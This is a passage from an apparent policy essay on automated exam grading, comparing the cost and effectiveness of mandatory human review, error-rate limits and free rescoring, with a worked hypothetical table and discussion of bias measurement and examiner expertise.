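American families have few ways to challenge a score outside the state's own process. The federal student records law, FERPA, lets parents ask a school to correct an inaccurate record, but not to reconsider a grade that the school recorded correctly. British students are in roughly the same position because they cannot challenge academic judgement, though in the American case a machine may have made the judgement.

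### The same duty, met well or badly

Rules that require a reviewer are based on the assumption that the reviewer will catch errors. The Greek experiment gives reason to doubt this, and the reviewer has to do the work either way.

In a hypothetical exam, software scores 100,000 answers and gets 10,000 wrong, half of them too low and half too high. A careful review takes six minutes per answer and corrects 60 per cent of the errors in the answers reviewed, while a hasty one takes one minute and corrects 20 per cent.

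| Arrangement | Answers a person reads | Hours of work | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of every answer | 100,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Hasty review of every answer | 100,000 | 1,667 | 2,000 |
| Careful review of the most doubtful 16% | 16,000 | 1,600 | 2,460 |
| Free rescoring on request | 10,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

The third row assumes that the doubtful answers contain 41 per cent of the wrong scores, as in the Stockholm test. The fourth assumes 10,000 requests that cover three in ten of the scores that are too low.

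The first two rows both satisfy a rule that a person must review every answer, although the first takes six times as many hours as the second and corrects three times as many errors. An agency that wants to save money will drift towards the second. The third row takes slightly less work than hasty review and corrects nearly a quarter more errors, but it breaks the rule because no person reads most of the answers.

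If the rule instead required an agency to keep wrong scores below 5 per cent after checking, only the first row would pass, with 4,000 errors left. The agency could spend the 10,000 hours on review, or it could look for better software and review less, but it would have no reason to pay for reviews that catch nothing.

### What limits on errors would cost

Someone has to measure the errors, which requires people to score a random sample of answers. Finding a gap between groups like the one in the routing illustration takes about 700 answers from each group. With four groups, that is 2,800 answers and 280 hours of scoring, which is small next to 10,000 hours. On an exam with 3,000 answers, people would have to score almost all of them.

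Testing grading software would cost England more than Texas because English exams rarely reuse questions or try them out beforehand. Williamson cites researchers who recommend testing the software afresh on each exam and admit that the extra human marking "significantly reduces the benefits". This would affect small awarding organisations most. Single schools could not do the testing themselves, so the company selling the software would have to do it for them.

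Measuring errors by group also requires data on students' ethnicity or disability, which schools have good reasons to protect. The same EU amendment that delayed the high-risk duties widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Somebody also has to choose the limit, and testing specialists at ETS, whom Williamson also cites, say that no single threshold suits every exam. The sample check compares the software's scores with human scores, so software that has learned the human scorers' bias would pass.

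Free rescoring would require none of this. The agency would bear the cost instead of the school or family. In Texas, that would mean giving up about $2.6 million in fees from unsuccessful requests in 2026 and paying for the many more requests that would follow. Schools would still have to find the doubtful essays unless the agency did so, and scores that were too high would remain if, as in Texas, a second reading could only raise a score.

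Requiring teachers to check every AI score looks cheaper than limiting the software's error rate because the checking doesn't appear in anyone's budget. Neither the school nor the software company pays extra for it. Teachers do it in the evenings and take the blame for the errors they miss. A limit on errors puts the burden on the agency or the seller, who can change the software, before any student gets a score. This is probably fairer for state exams, which produce enough scores to measure errors properly. In a class of 30, nobody can calculate a useful error rate, and a teacher who marks the work before looking at the AI's score is still the best protection a student has.

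Both kinds of rule depend on people who know how to mark. Many of England's examiners are working teachers who mark exams each summer and take what they learn back to their classrooms. Williamson warns that replacing them with software would leave fewer people with the expertise to step in when it fails. Exam boards now maintain that expertise by paying examiners to mark. If they stopped, someone would have to fund training instead, and Williamson doubts that the funding would last.
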